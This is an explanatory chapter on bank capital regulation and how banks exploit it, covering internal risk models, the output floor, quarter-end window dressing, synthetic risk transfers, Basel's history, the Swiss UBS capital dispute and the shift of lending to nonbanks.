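Basel II let banks estimate the risk of their own loans. The main input is the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and the Basel formula converts it into a risk weight:

Risk weight = 12.5 × L × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − p] × M

Here p is the probability of default, and L is the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default, which is 45% in the simpler version of the method. R measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together, M adjusts for the length of the loan, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term in the square brackets is the share of borrowers that would default in the worst year in a thousand. Subtracting p leaves out the defaults the bank expects in an ordinary year.

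The example bank from the section on ratios has 8 of equity, 40 of mortgages and 40 of company loans. Suppose its supervisor lets it use a model for the company loans only.

| Method for company loans | Their risk weight | Total risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio | Equity needed at 10.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 60 | 13.3% | 6.3 |
| Model, default probability 0.5% | 70% | 47.8 | 16.7% | 5.0 |
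| Model, default probability 0.25% | 49% | 39.8 | 20.1% | 4.2 |

The bank has the same loans and equity in every row. If it halved its estimate from 0.5% to 0.25%, it would need 0.8 less equity.

Supervisors must approve each model, but a modest understatement of risk is hard to detect. If 1,000 companies each have a 0.4% chance of defaulting in a year, about four will default. A model that estimates 0.3% predicts three. One extra default could be bad luck, and even if companies defaulted independently, a supervisor would need about ten years of such results to rule that out.

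Researchers found a better test in Germany. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 applied to use models, and these 45 made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years, and the banks had to report estimates for their other portfolios too. Two banks that lent to the same company could therefore both estimate its chance of defaulting in the next year, with the estimate determining the capital requirement at only one of them.

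*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared such estimates from 2008 to 2012. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital requirement. This lowered the requirement by about 12.5% to 17.5%. The averages for all loans show the same tendency.

| Loans by the 45 banks | Estimate set the requirement | Estimate did not |
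|---|---|---|
| Average reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that actually defaulted, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans with the lower reported risk defaulted more often, and the banks charged more for them, so the people who set the prices seem to have known something the models left out. If the banks had used actual default rates, the capital required for the loans under models would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher.

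The German recession of 2009 cannot fully explain the gap between estimated and actual defaults. Models fitted to good years will underestimate defaults in a bad one, but the gap persisted through the recovery, and the same banks' estimates for their other loans were roughly right or too high. The order of approval doesn't explain the gap either, because supervisors approved the best models first, which should have made the approved estimates more accurate. Understatement was also greatest at the banks that gained most from it, which were those with little spare capital and those for which loans made up most of the balance sheet.

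The banks understated risk more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimate when an existing loan moved to the new method, so the banks do not appear to have simply lowered the numbers on old loans. One possibility is that lenders had less reason to put unfavorable impressions of a customer into the model. That would be harder to police than fraud, because nobody would have had to falsify anything.

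American evidence supports the same conclusion, though less conclusively. Large companies often borrow from a group of banks under a single loan, and US supervisors collect each bank's estimate of the risk. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk on the same loan. The difference in the estimated probability of default was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%.

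Banks with little capital might report lower risk estimates simply because they are more optimistic. Plosser and Santos therefore checked whether a bank's estimates moved with its own capital over time, and found that they did. The effect was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Low-capital banks' estimates also predicted the loans' interest rates less well. However, some banks in the sample were still in a trial period when the models did not yet determine their capital requirements, so they had less incentive to understate risk.

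The German and American studies disagree on which loans are most affected. The curve relating the risk weight to the probability of default is steep at low probabilities and flatter at high ones. Behn and colleagues reason that banks gain most by understating the risk of safe borrowers, and they find the most understatement there. Plosser and Santos reason that a risky borrower's estimate has to move further to save the same capital, and they find more understatement for risky borrowers. Since the same curve can account for opposite results, it adds little support to either study. The comparisons of the same borrower across banks are much stronger evidence.

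Banks' models can differ without being biased. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also compared estimates for shared loans, from nine large American banks. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared 32 international banks' assessments of the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. If every bank's true capital ratio had been 10%, the outliers could have reported anything from 8% to 12%, though most banks were closer together.

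The Committee also looked at the actual assets of more than 100 banks and found that real differences in those assets explained most of the variation in risk weights. Its exercise on shared borrowers could not show which banks had judged them correctly. Few borrowers of that kind default, so honest modelers have little data and can reach different answers. Testing banks on identical portfolios can identify models that need a closer look, but it will miss an error that all the banks share.

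### The output floor and the American alternative

The Basel Committee responded in 2017 with the output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the figure calculated under the standard method, according to *Basel III Finally Finalized*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

For the example bank, the floor is 72.5% of 60, or 43.5. With a default estimate of 0.5%, the bank has risk-weighted assets of 47.8, so the floor has no effect. If the bank lowers the estimate to 0.25%, the floor raises risk-weighted assets from 39.8 to 43.5, and the bank needs 4.6 of equity instead of 4.2. This offsets a little under half of what the bank gained from the lower estimate. But if 0.25% was the honest estimate, the bank now needs more equity than its risk warrants, and lending to even safer companies would not reduce the requirement.

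The floor has some effect in practice. The Basel Committee's monitoring of 84 large banks found that the final part of Basel III would have raised their minimum capital by 2.1% at the end of 2024, partly because of the floor (*Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%*).

In March 2026, American regulators proposed a more drastic remedy, under which the largest banks would stop using their own models for credit risk and operational risk, which covers losses from failures such as fraud. A single standard calculation would replace the two that these banks must make now. The proposal also omits the output floor, as the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains. A floor would have much less to limit if banks no longer used their own models for loans.

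The change is smaller than it sounds because American banks already have to meet the stricter of the two calculations, so their models cannot reduce the overall requirement below the standard one. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) reproduces the regulators' estimates of risk-weighted assets for the nine largest bank holding companies: $7.36 trillion with models, $7.67 trillion under the present standard method and $7.82 trillion under the proposal.

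Banks could still use models for trading risk, where the lack of a floor matters more. According to *US blows the floors off Basel III*, American regulators had fought to include the floors in the international agreement. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, criticized "downward deviations" from Basel, while Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle Bowman rejected "blind adherence" to global standards.

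Instead of a floor, the proposal relies on testing trading models against results. Each trading desk must show that its model matches the profits and losses the desk records, and that the model allows for large enough losses. A desk that fails badly goes back to the standard method, which usually requires more capital. Such testing suits trading better than lending, because a desk produces a result every working day, while a loan portfolio may produce a handful of defaults a year. The proposal would delay the penalties for one of the two tests by three years.

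The standard method for loans would also still rely partly on banks' own judgment. A loan to a company that the bank rates as investment grade gets a risk weight of 65%, and loans to most other companies get 100%. With a 10.5% equity requirement, moving borrowers into the investment-grade category reduces the equity needed for every 100 lent from 10.5 to 6.8. A 2023 version of the proposal would have limited the lower weight to companies with publicly traded securities, for which outside information is easier to find.

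According to Debevoise, a bank must also use the ratings in its important business decisions, update them at least yearly and have someone independent validate the system every year. German supervisors similarly required banks to validate their models annually and to show that they had used a model internally for at least three years before it could set their capital, but the estimates were still too low. A yes-or-no category gives banks fewer numbers to shade than a full model does, but moving a borrower from just below the line to just above it now makes a large difference to the capital required.

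### Shrinking on reporting dates

If supervisors or investors see a bank's ratio only on the last day of a quarter, the bank has a reason to make the ratio look better on that day. The investment bank Lehman Brothers did this with a transaction called Repo 105. In an ordinary repo, a firm borrows cash, hands over securities as collateral and agrees to buy them back a few days later. The securities stay on its balance sheet because the deal is a loan. Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105 for every 100 of cash, a larger margin than usual, and argued that this allowed it to record the deal as a sale.

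Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and equity of 4. Just before the quarter ends, it hands over securities worth 10.5 and receives 10 in cash. It records the remaining 0.5 as a claim on the other party and uses the 10 to repay debts. Its balance sheet shrinks to 90, and its ratio of equity to assets rises from 4% to 4.4%. Days later it borrows 10 again to buy the securities back.

The court-appointed examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy reported in 2010 that the firm had removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet in this way at the end of its second quarter of 2008. Lehman told investors that its net assets were 12.1 times its equity. Without Repo 105, the figure would have been 13.9. Lehman did this more to reassure investors and rating agencies than to satisfy a capital rule, but a regulator who uses quarter-end figures can be misled in the same way.

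Banks subject to the G-SIB surcharge have a similar incentive at the end of the year. Under Basel's bands, a bank with a score of 230 to 329 has a surcharge of 1.5%, and one with a score of 330 to 429 has a surcharge of 2%. If a bank normally scores 340 but gets down to 325 on 31 December, its surcharge falls by half a percentage point. With risk-weighted assets of $1 trillion, it needs $5 billion less equity for as long as that surcharge applies.

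Berry, Khan and Rezende, economists at the Federal Reserve, reported in 2020 that the largest American banks lowered their scores in the fourth quarter, chiefly by reducing their derivatives. Some slowdown in late December is normal, so the dip alone does not prove intent. The repo market provides stronger evidence, because European and American dealers faced different rules. In 2017 Egelhof, Martin and Zinsmeister of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported that European dealers, whose leverage ratios depended on quarter-end figures, cut their repo borrowing sharply at the end of each quarter. American dealers, whose ratios used daily averages, did not cut back in the same way.

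Averaging removes most of the gain from a brief reduction. If the bank in the example reduces its score from 340 to 325 for ten days, its average over the year is still 339.6. To get below 330, it would have to stay at 325 for about eight months, and by then it really would be a less important bank for most of the year. An average of 12 month-end figures is easier to exploit, because the bank can shrink for just one day at the end of each month.

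Both the 2023 and the 2026 American proposals would replace the year-end date with averages of daily or monthly values, according to Simpson Thacher. They would also make the surcharge rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5 under the method that usually sets it. A bank that dipped just below a threshold would then reduce its required capital by $1 billion instead of $5 billion on the same assets. Smaller steps weaken the incentive to dip below a threshold on any measurement date, so they would help even where daily data are too expensive to collect.

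### Paying others to take the first losses

In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps its loans but pays investors, often private funds, to bear the first losses on them. In a common form, the investors buy a note from the bank, and the bank repays less of it if the loans go bad. Because the bank already has the investors' money, it doesn't depend on them to pay when losses occur.

Suppose investors agree to take the first 12.5 of losses on a bank's pool of company loans worth 100. The bank keeps the safer 87.5, which has a risk weight of 20% under the rules.

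| | Without the transfer | With the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets | 100 | 17.5 |
| Equity needed at 10.5% | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Investors' money that takes losses first | 0 | 12.5 |

If investors charge 6% a year for the risk, the bank pays 0.75 a year. Replacing 8.7 of equity with debt saves the bank 0.87 a year, using the 13% return on equity and 3% return on debt from the earlier examples, so the deal is worthwhile.

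On these figures, the arrangement isn't regulatory arbitrage, because more money is available to absorb losses on these loans than before. The bank can recover its losses from the investors, so if the pool loses 5, the investors lose 5 and the bank loses nothing. With the conduits, investors could turn to the bank for repayment.

One concern is that the bank can use the 8.7 of equity to support about 82 of new loans, which have no such protection. The investors' 12.5 covers losses only in this pool, whereas equity absorbs losses anywhere in the bank. Another concern is that the protection may expire while the bank still needs it. In a recession, new investors might charge far more or stay away, and the bank would then have to raise the equity when that is hardest to do.

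Risk can also return to banks through the investors' own borrowing. If a fund buys the note for 12.5, using 7.5 borrowed from another bank, and the pool then loses 10, the note is worth only 2.5. The fund loses its own 5, and the lending bank loses the other 5. The first bank's capital requirement fell because of protection that a second bank partly financed.

Banks have used these deals for more than $1 trillion of loans since 2016, with much of the recent growth in the United States (Cortes, Fernandez Dionis and colleagues, 2025). *Recycling Risk*, their working paper for the International Monetary Fund, concludes that tighter rules and the market's fairly small size have contained the danger to financial stability so far. It also warns about borrowed money, the need to renew protection, and complicated terms that can obscure whether the bank has really passed on the risk. Investors seeking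 high returns may accept weaker loans.

This is reassuring about the present, but it is weak evidence about a severe downturn because the market has not yet been through a long wave of company defaults. The $1 trillion is the value of the loans, and investors bear only part of the losses on them. To trace the risk, a supervisor would need to know who the investors are and which banks lend to them, so Cortes and colleagues call for fuller reporting and disclosure.

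American regulators proposed in 2026 to make the deals easier to use. The Federal Reserve now decides bank by bank how to treat certain notes that a bank issues directly to investors. The proposal would recognize such cash-funded protection under a general rule. It would also lower the minimum risk weights for some securitizations, which are pools of loans divided into safer and riskier parts. Experts consulted for *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* (Volkova, 2026) say this could encourage banks to finance or hold more assets linked to private credit funds. Banks would then have closer ties to some of the kinds of firms that sell them protection.

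### Simple rules against risk-sensitive ones

All these methods exploit a gap between risk and the way a rule measures it. Some regulators conclude that the measure should be more accurate, and others that it should be simpler. The best-known case for simplicity is "The dog and the frisbee", a 2012 speech by Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, written with his colleague Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing physics by running so that the angle of its gaze stays about the same. Haldane argued that simple rules can also work better than complex ones when the world is too uncertain to model.

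Among about 100 large banks examined in the speech, equity relative to total assets at the end of 2006 predicted which would fail better than risk-weighted ratios did. Behn and colleagues add that a detailed rule is better if the regulator can check the details, but if the regulated firm knows much more, a coarse rule may leave it less room to choose its own requirement. Some German banks had over 100 risk models with thousands of parameters. Banks also understated risk much more under the advanced version of the method, in which they estimate several inputs instead of just the probability of default.

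Defenders of risk-sensitive rules answer that a flat ratio rewards banks for holding the riskiest assets. Suppose a bank can choose between two loans of 100, and the riskier one earns twice as much after expected losses.

| | Safer loan | Riskier loan |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Return on equity if both need 8 of equity | 10% | 20% |
| Return on equity if the safer loan needs 4 and the riskier one 8 | 20% | 20% |

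Under the flat rule, the bank earns twice as much on its equity by choosing the riskier loan, whereas accurate risk weights give it no reason to prefer either. Basel I had also rewarded riskier lending in this way, and regulators had turned to models to fix that. A high enough flat ratio would leave owners with more to lose from the riskier loan, but the bank would still need no more equity for it than for the safer one.

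Standard risk weights can also mislead, even when banks don't use their own models. The risk-weighted rules required no capital against the bonds of euro-area governments, some of which got into serious financial trouble from 2009. A low weight can also create risk by drawing so many banks into the same asset that trouble in it threatens them all. Behn and colleagues cite the argument that this happened with American mortgage securities.

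Haldane's evidence about 2006 has a weakness that applies to any promising measure. Most large European banks had no leverage requirement then, so they had little reason to manage their leverage ratios. Acharya and colleagues use the leverage ratio to identify banks short of capital because banks were targeting the risk-weighted ratio instead. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. If the leverage ratio became the main rule, banks would try to lower the exposures it counts. Relying on a long rulebook instead would give them more gaps to find. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect bank employees to use AI to get around controls while staying within the law.

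Because both measures have weaknesses, there is a good case for Basel III's combination of a leverage ratio and a risk-weighted ratio, with the leverage ratio set high enough to constrain banks. The combination works only if the two ratios don't depend on the same disputed fact. American banks were subject to both ratios in 2004, but their conduits largely escaped them. A regulator therefore has to decide what belongs to the bank before comparing ways to measure it, and should look for figures that would be expensive for the bank to distort. In Germany, the interest rates banks charged on loans were a better guide to the loans' risk than the estimates the banks gave their supervisors.

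## Covering competitors abroad and outside banking

A capital rule binds only firms under the regulator's authority. Banks in other countries and lenders that aren't banks can take business from the banks that must comply.

Suppose two banks compete to lend 100 to a large company. One must fund the loan with 8 of equity and the other with 3. If shareholders demand 13% and lenders 3%, the extra 5 of equity costs the first bank 0.5 a year, so its rival can charge half a percentage point less. Even if shareholders accept a lower return from the safer bank, the rival might undercut it by 0.3 points. Large companies can borrow from banks in several countries, so a gap of that size can determine which bank makes the loan.

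### How the 1988 accord began

When Congress told regulators in 1983 to enforce capital requirements, American banks objected that they would lose business to foreign rivals. They worried most about Japanese banks, which held little capital and would later make more than a third of the world's international loans. In the same law, Congress therefore directed American officials to press other governments to strengthen their banks' capital.

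The Basel Committee made slow progress because its members defined capital in different ways, so the Americans and the British went ahead by themselves and announced a common measure of capital on 8 January 1987, after three months of talks. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) attributes the initiative to "growing demands from banks with international activities" for supervisors to bring their rules together. Feldberg (1990) adds that fiercer competition had reduced profit margins and shown how much national differences in supervision affected a bank's profits.

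The agreement put pressure on every country outside it, because a bank that wanted to operate internationally needed offices in New York and London. According to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, a 1978 law already subjected foreign banks operating in the United States to requirements equivalent to those for American banks. Japan and the other members of the Basel Committee could either negotiate a common standard or risk having to meet an Anglo-American one. The committee reached a preliminary agreement in December 1987 and published the final accord in July 1988.

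Japan won a concession on the definition of capital. Japanese banks owned large amounts of company shares that had risen far above their purchase price, and the accord let banks count 45% of these unrealized gains toward total capital. When the Tokyo stock market began to crash in 1990, much of this capital disappeared just as the banks' borrowers got into financial trouble.

Historians disagree about whether regulators mainly wanted safer banks or fairer competition. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein stressed market pressure, a shared understanding among regulators and leadership by the two big financial powers. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American politicians wanted to shift part of the cost of regulation onto Japanese banks. Kapstein's version is more familiar, but *How banking crises drive capital regulation*, a chapter on the history of these rules, notes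 that many later accounts started from his narrative, so their agreement with him is only weak evidence that he was right.

The accord may have failed if its aim was to remove the Japanese banks' advantage. The economist John Wagster studied bank share prices in seven countries during the negotiations and reported in 1996 that only Japanese banks' shareholders gained significantly, by about 32%. Still, banks that objected to capital rules because their rivals were unregulated had a reason to support extending the rules to those rivals. AI developers who fear being undercut might have a similar reason to support a common standard.

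### What holds the agreement together

The agreement has no legal force, so it depends on peer review, access to markets and reputation. The Basel Committee grades each member's rules on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. In 2014 it gave the European Union the second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant". One reason was an exemption from a capital charge on derivatives with ordinary companies, which the EU has kept. A bad grade therefore seems to have little effect on a large member that wants to keep an exemption.

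Other countries can apply stronger pressure through market access, by penalizing foreign banks whose home rules fall short. Cecchetti, Schoenholtz and Kress report that some European lawmakers have suggested doing this to American banks if the United States doesn't adopt the final part of Basel III. The threat is more credible from a country with a major financial center than from one that foreign banks can easily do without. A country that carries out the threat may also deprive its own companies of a lender and expose its banks to retaliation.

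Reputation can make higher capital attractive even to the bank that must raise it. Customers, especially those with large uninsured deposits, prefer a bank they expect to survive. Cecchetti and his coauthors point out that the United States went beyond the international minimum when it adopted the first part of Basel III, yet its large banks have been persistently more profitable than European ones. This is good evidence that a stricter rule doesn't have to ruin a country's banks, but it doesn't show that the rule helped them, because American banks also had a stronger economy and deeper financial markets at home.

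### Delays to the trading-book rules

The agreement is currently weakest on the trading book, the securities and derivatives that a bank holds to trade. The last part of Basel III changes how banks calculate the capital they need against losses on these holdings. Trading is easier to move between countries than most lending, because a dealer in Paris and one in New York can offer an investor the same contract.

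The EU has applied most of the 2017 reforms since January 2025. It postponed the trading-book rules by a year in 2024 and by another year in 2025, to January 2027. The Bank of England postponed its whole package until January 2027 and gave banks a further year to adopt the new rules for trading models. At the beginning of December 2026, neither had brought the trading-book rules into force, and the Federal Reserve had yet to vote on the US version.

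European and British authorities cited American inaction as a reason for their delays. Each authority can reasonably wait if it expects the others to wait, and then none has to take responsibility for abandoning the standard. Cecchetti and his coauthors warn that this could turn into a race to the bottom. So far the damage is more limited, because the delays affect one part of the package and leave in place the higher ratios that countries adopted after the financial crisis.

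Part of the difficulty comes from confusing a common method of calculating capital requirements with a higher requirement. A country could adopt the Basel calculations and lower its other requirements to keep total capital unchanged. Kress and his coauthors recommend that the United States do at least this, although they also favor higher capital. It would make banks' ratios easier to compare, but would not provide much of the protection that higher capital would add.

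### Switzerland's dispute with UBS

Switzerland wants to exceed the international minimum, which would leave its banks competing with foreign banks that only have to meet it. In March 2023 the Swiss government, the Federal Council, arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, which was close to failure. Switzerland now has one global bank that is very large for its economy. The Federal Council has proposed that UBS's Swiss parent bank fund its foreign subsidiaries entirely with CET1. At present CET1 funds about 45% of them, and the parent can borrow much of the rest.

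When a foreign subsidiary loses value, the parent's CET1 falls by the full loss, but its requirement falls only by the share that CET1 had to fund:

CET1 shortfall = loss in value × (1 − share funded with CET1)

The Federal Department of Finance's *Implementation of too-big-to-fail measures* (2026) gives the example of a $10 billion loss, which under current rules would leave the parent $5.5 billion short of the capital needed for its other business. The table applies the same calculation to the options the Swiss parliament has considered.

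| Share funded with CET1 | Shortfall after a $10 billion loss | Position in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | $5.5 billion | Present rules |
| 50% | $5 billion | Upper-house committee, August 2026 |
| 80% | $2 billion | Narrowly rejected by a lower-house committee |
| 90% | $1 billion | Upper house, September 2026 |
| 100% | 0 | Federal Council |

A bank with enough spare capital can absorb this shortfall and still meet its requirement. At Credit Suisse, however, the shortfall hindered efforts to shrink the bank in an orderly way. According to the department, the bank could not recover by selling foreign subsidiaries because it had only partly funded them with capital, and selling at a loss would have weakened the parent.

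UBS (2026) replies that full backing would "over-insure" against an unrealistic event in which every foreign subsidiary becomes worthless at once. This misses the government's main point, since the table shows a shortfall after even a modest loss. UBS's better argument is that its bonds already protect taxpayers, because regulators can write them down or convert them into shares if the bank fails. The government wants the bank to be able to rescue itself before that stage. The committee's 50% option would have let UBS cover the rest with one type of these bonds, but the department says that type absorbs losses too late to help a bank that is still trying to recover.

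The two sides also estimate the cost differently. The department estimates that its measures would raise the parent's CET1 requirement by about $20 billion, but that UBS would have to build up only about $9 billion because it already has more capital than it needs. Swissinfo reported that the Swiss National Bank counts $9 billion of reserves at UBS's Swiss unit and concludes that UBS already has enough capital to comply. UBS puts the effect of the government's measures at $22 billion.

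Two experts commissioned by the government estimated the yearly cost of an extra $10 billion of CET1. One put it at $320 million, assuming that investors would accept lower returns from a safer bank. The other assumed that returns would stay the same and put it at $560 million. The first estimate is 43% lower, close to the lowest Modigliani–Miller offset that Miles and colleagues found for British banks, although the experts may also have made other assumptions that differed. Their estimates imply that an extra $9 billion would cost roughly $290 million to $500 million a year.

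UBS's larger figures include more than the reform. The bank estimates that the 90% version would bring the extra CET1 it has needed since buying Credit Suisse to $33 billion, at a total cost of $2.5 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026). Of that $33 billion, $16 billion comes from the 90% requirement, $2 billion from changes the government has already made by ordinance, and $15 billion from existing rules that apply because UBS became bigger.

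The department calculates that UBS's group-wide CET1 ratio would be 15.5% under the full proposal, within the range of its international peers. This suggests that UBS could comply and still resemble other large banks, though the ratio depends on decisions its managers haven't made yet. The equity needed to expand abroad would rise more sharply. If UBS bought a foreign business for 10, the parent would have to fund all 10 with equity, where it now needs about 4.5. The government accepts this increase so that foreign growth doesn't put the Swiss parent at risk. It also plans to phase the rule in, starting at 65% and, according to UBS, adding five percentage points a year.

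UBS's ability to leave gives it unusual influence. Artisan Partners, an investment firm with more than 60 million UBS shares, urged the board in September to move the bank out of Switzerland. EconoTimes also cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that UBS was preparing options that could include moving its headquarters or merging with another bank. Foy (2026), in *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?*, describes less drastic choices, from retaining more capital to shrinking abroad. If UBS moved, Switzerland would lose jobs and tax revenue, but another country would take on much of the burden of a future rescue and might set strict conditions of its own.

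Parliament has grown more cautious about tightening capital rules since the rescue. In May 2023 the lower house voted for a leverage ratio of at least 15% for banks like UBS, a far harsher measure that the upper house has not approved. By November 2025 parliament's economic committee was warning the government "not to exceed international standards", according to Bloomberg's *UBS Gets Sign of Support From Swiss Lawmakers in Capital Row* (2025).

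Even so, the threat to leave has so far only softened the rule slightly, to 90% backing, and has not stopped it. The upper house rejected full backing by 23 votes to 22 in September 2026, then chose 90% by 29 to 16. On 24 November the lower-house committee preferred 90% to 80% by 13 votes to 12, according to Blick's *La commission du National rend sa décision sur la lex UBS* (2026). The banking lobby attacked the decision the same day. The full lower house is due to debate the bill in December, and 50,000 voters could later demand a referendum on it.

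### Lenders outside banking

Even if every country applied the same rule to its banks, borrowers could go to lenders that don't take deposits. These nonbanks include mortgage companies, investment funds and private credit funds, which raise money from investors and lend it directly to companies. Research on American lending finds that capital rules have encouraged a shift from banks to nonbanks, though other forces have also contributed.

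In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), Buchak, Matvos and colleagues examined why nonbanks' share of new American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, to about half. They compared counties where local banks had come under more regulatory pressure with counties where they had come under less. They looked at four sources of pressure: capital requirements, stricter treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over past loans, and a change of supervisor for some lenders. In every case, banks retreated more where the pressure was greater, and nonbanks filled part of the gap.

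Their model of the mortgage market attributes about 60% of nonbanks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology, such as online applications. The 60% covers all regulatory pressure, so it overstates the effect of capital requirements alone. Mortgages are also unusually easy to move out of banks. A mortgage company can sell its loans soon after making them, usually with a federal guarantee against default, so it needs no deposits and little capital of its own.

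Company loans shared among several banks allow a cleaner comparison. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) uses US supervisors' records to compare banks that held parts of the same loan at the same time. Banks with less capital were more likely to sell their part, particularly when the loan carried a high capital requirement, and nonbanks bought what they sold. The paper confirms the pattern using unexpected features of the US Basel III rules that affected some banks more than others.

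In *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (2025), Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein examined business development companies, American investment funds that lend mainly to medium-sized firms. They calculated capital ratios as if the funds were banks and found that these were typically well above 30% of risk-weighted assets. The funds also borrow heavily from banks. Chernenko and colleagues argue that banks lend to the funds instead of directly to the firms because a loan to a fund requires much less capital, which gives the bank a higher return on its equity.

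Capital rules don't always drive lending out of banks. Cecchetti, Schoenholtz and Kress cite evidence that American banks increased their share of credit to households and non-financial companies between 2011 and 2016, while their capital requirements rose. Business may also return when requirements fall. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, predicts that the revised American proposal would bring banks back to mortgage lending, which they had neglected, but this is an opinion article about a rule not yet in force.

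### Whether the shift defeats the rule

If a loan moves from a bank to a lender with more equity and patient investors, the capital rule may have achieved its purpose in an unexpected way. For example, a bank could lend 100 to medium-sized companies, or lend 60 to a fund that adds 40 from its investors and makes the same loans. The bank's loan to the fund can have a risk weight of 20% if the fund's investors take losses first.

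| | Bank lends to the companies | Bank lends to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's loan | 100 | 60 |
| Bank equity needed at 10.5% | 10.5 | 1.3 |
| Fund investors' equity | 0 | 40 |
| Bank's loss if the companies' loans lose 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Bank's loss if the companies' loans lose 45 | 45 | 5 |

The second arrangement has about four times as much equity behind the same loans. The low risk weight is justified here because the bank is safer. The danger comes from how much of this lending the bank can do. Under the risk-weighted rule alone, 10.5 of equity would support 500 of loans to such funds. The 3% leverage ratio would limit these loans to 350, but a loss of 45% on the companies' loans would then cost the bank 29, nearly three times its equity. Losses that large are very unlikely across a broad range of companies, but more plausible if the funds have all lent to one troubled industry.

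Other nonbanks are less resilient than business development companies. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues obtained financial reports from American mortgage companies and similar lenders for *Banking without Deposits* (2020). These lenders had about twice as much equity as comparable banks, but the largest had no more than banks of similar size. Like banks, they financed long-term loans with short-term debt. But they have no deposit insurance or automatic access to central bank loans, so they may have to stop lending if creditors refuse to renew that debt.

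Irani and colleagues found that in 2008, loans held by nonbanks with unstable funding were less likely to be renewed than other loans, and their prices fluctuated more. Moving lending from banks to nonbanks can therefore protect depositors and still harm borrowers in a crisis.

Much of the short-term debt comes from banks, so trouble at the borrowers can also hurt the banks. The rating agency Moody's reported in October 2025 that American banks had lent about $1.2 trillion to nonbank financial firms, a little over 10% of all their loans, compared with less than 4% a decade earlier. Private credit providers owed nearly $300 billion of it. Banks had also promised credit lines that nonbanks had not yet used. Borrowers tend to draw on these when markets freeze, which is when banks most want to conserve cash.

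### What a regulator can do about nonbanks

A regulator can address the competitive problem directly by applying the rule to more firms. This is easiest where nonbanks depend on something the government controls. Since the end of 2024, Ginnie Mae, the federal agency that guarantees securities backed by government-insured mortgages, has required nonbank mortgage companies that use its guarantee to have capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets. It has the same kind of power over them that New York and London had over Japanese banks in 1987. Elsewhere the regulator may need new legislation, and firms just outside the rule's wider scope will gain the advantage next. There is also little reason to impose a bank's requirement on a fund that already has several times as much equity.

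The regulator can instead leave nonbanks alone and require banks to hold more equity against loans to them. In the example, raising the risk weight on the loan to the fund from 20% to 50% would increase the bank's required equity from 1.3 to 3.2. Supervisors already have authority over the bank, and the extra equity protects it even if the fund fails. But a high requirement also makes it more expensive for well-capitalized funds to borrow, and they may turn to insurers or foreign banks that are not subject to it. Varying the requirement with the fund's own equity would avoid some of this, if supervisors could check the fund's figures.

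Letting lending move from banks to nonbanks makes sense where losses fall on investors who knew the risk and can't withdraw their money suddenly. Business development companies that sell permanent shares nearly fit this description. The move is much harder to defend when the nonbank relies on short-term bank credit, because the banking system may end up carrying the risk with less capital behind it. To tell the two cases apart, a regulator needs to know how each nonbank funds itself and how much it owes to banks, even if the regulator never sets a capital requirement for nonbanks.

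## Deciding which firms are covered: Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators usually apply their strictest rules only to large banks, whose failures do the most harm. Smaller banks also find the rules harder to afford. A compliance program that costs $50 million a year, for example, equals 0.1% of assets at a $50 billion bank but only 0.0025% at a $2 trillion bank. Regulators therefore have to choose the size at which the stricter rules begin. The United States raised that size in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank that served technology companies and their investors, was one of the banks that benefited, and it failed in March 2023.

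### The 2018 law and the 2019 rule

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter standards, including stress tests and liquidity rules, for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to apply to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion.

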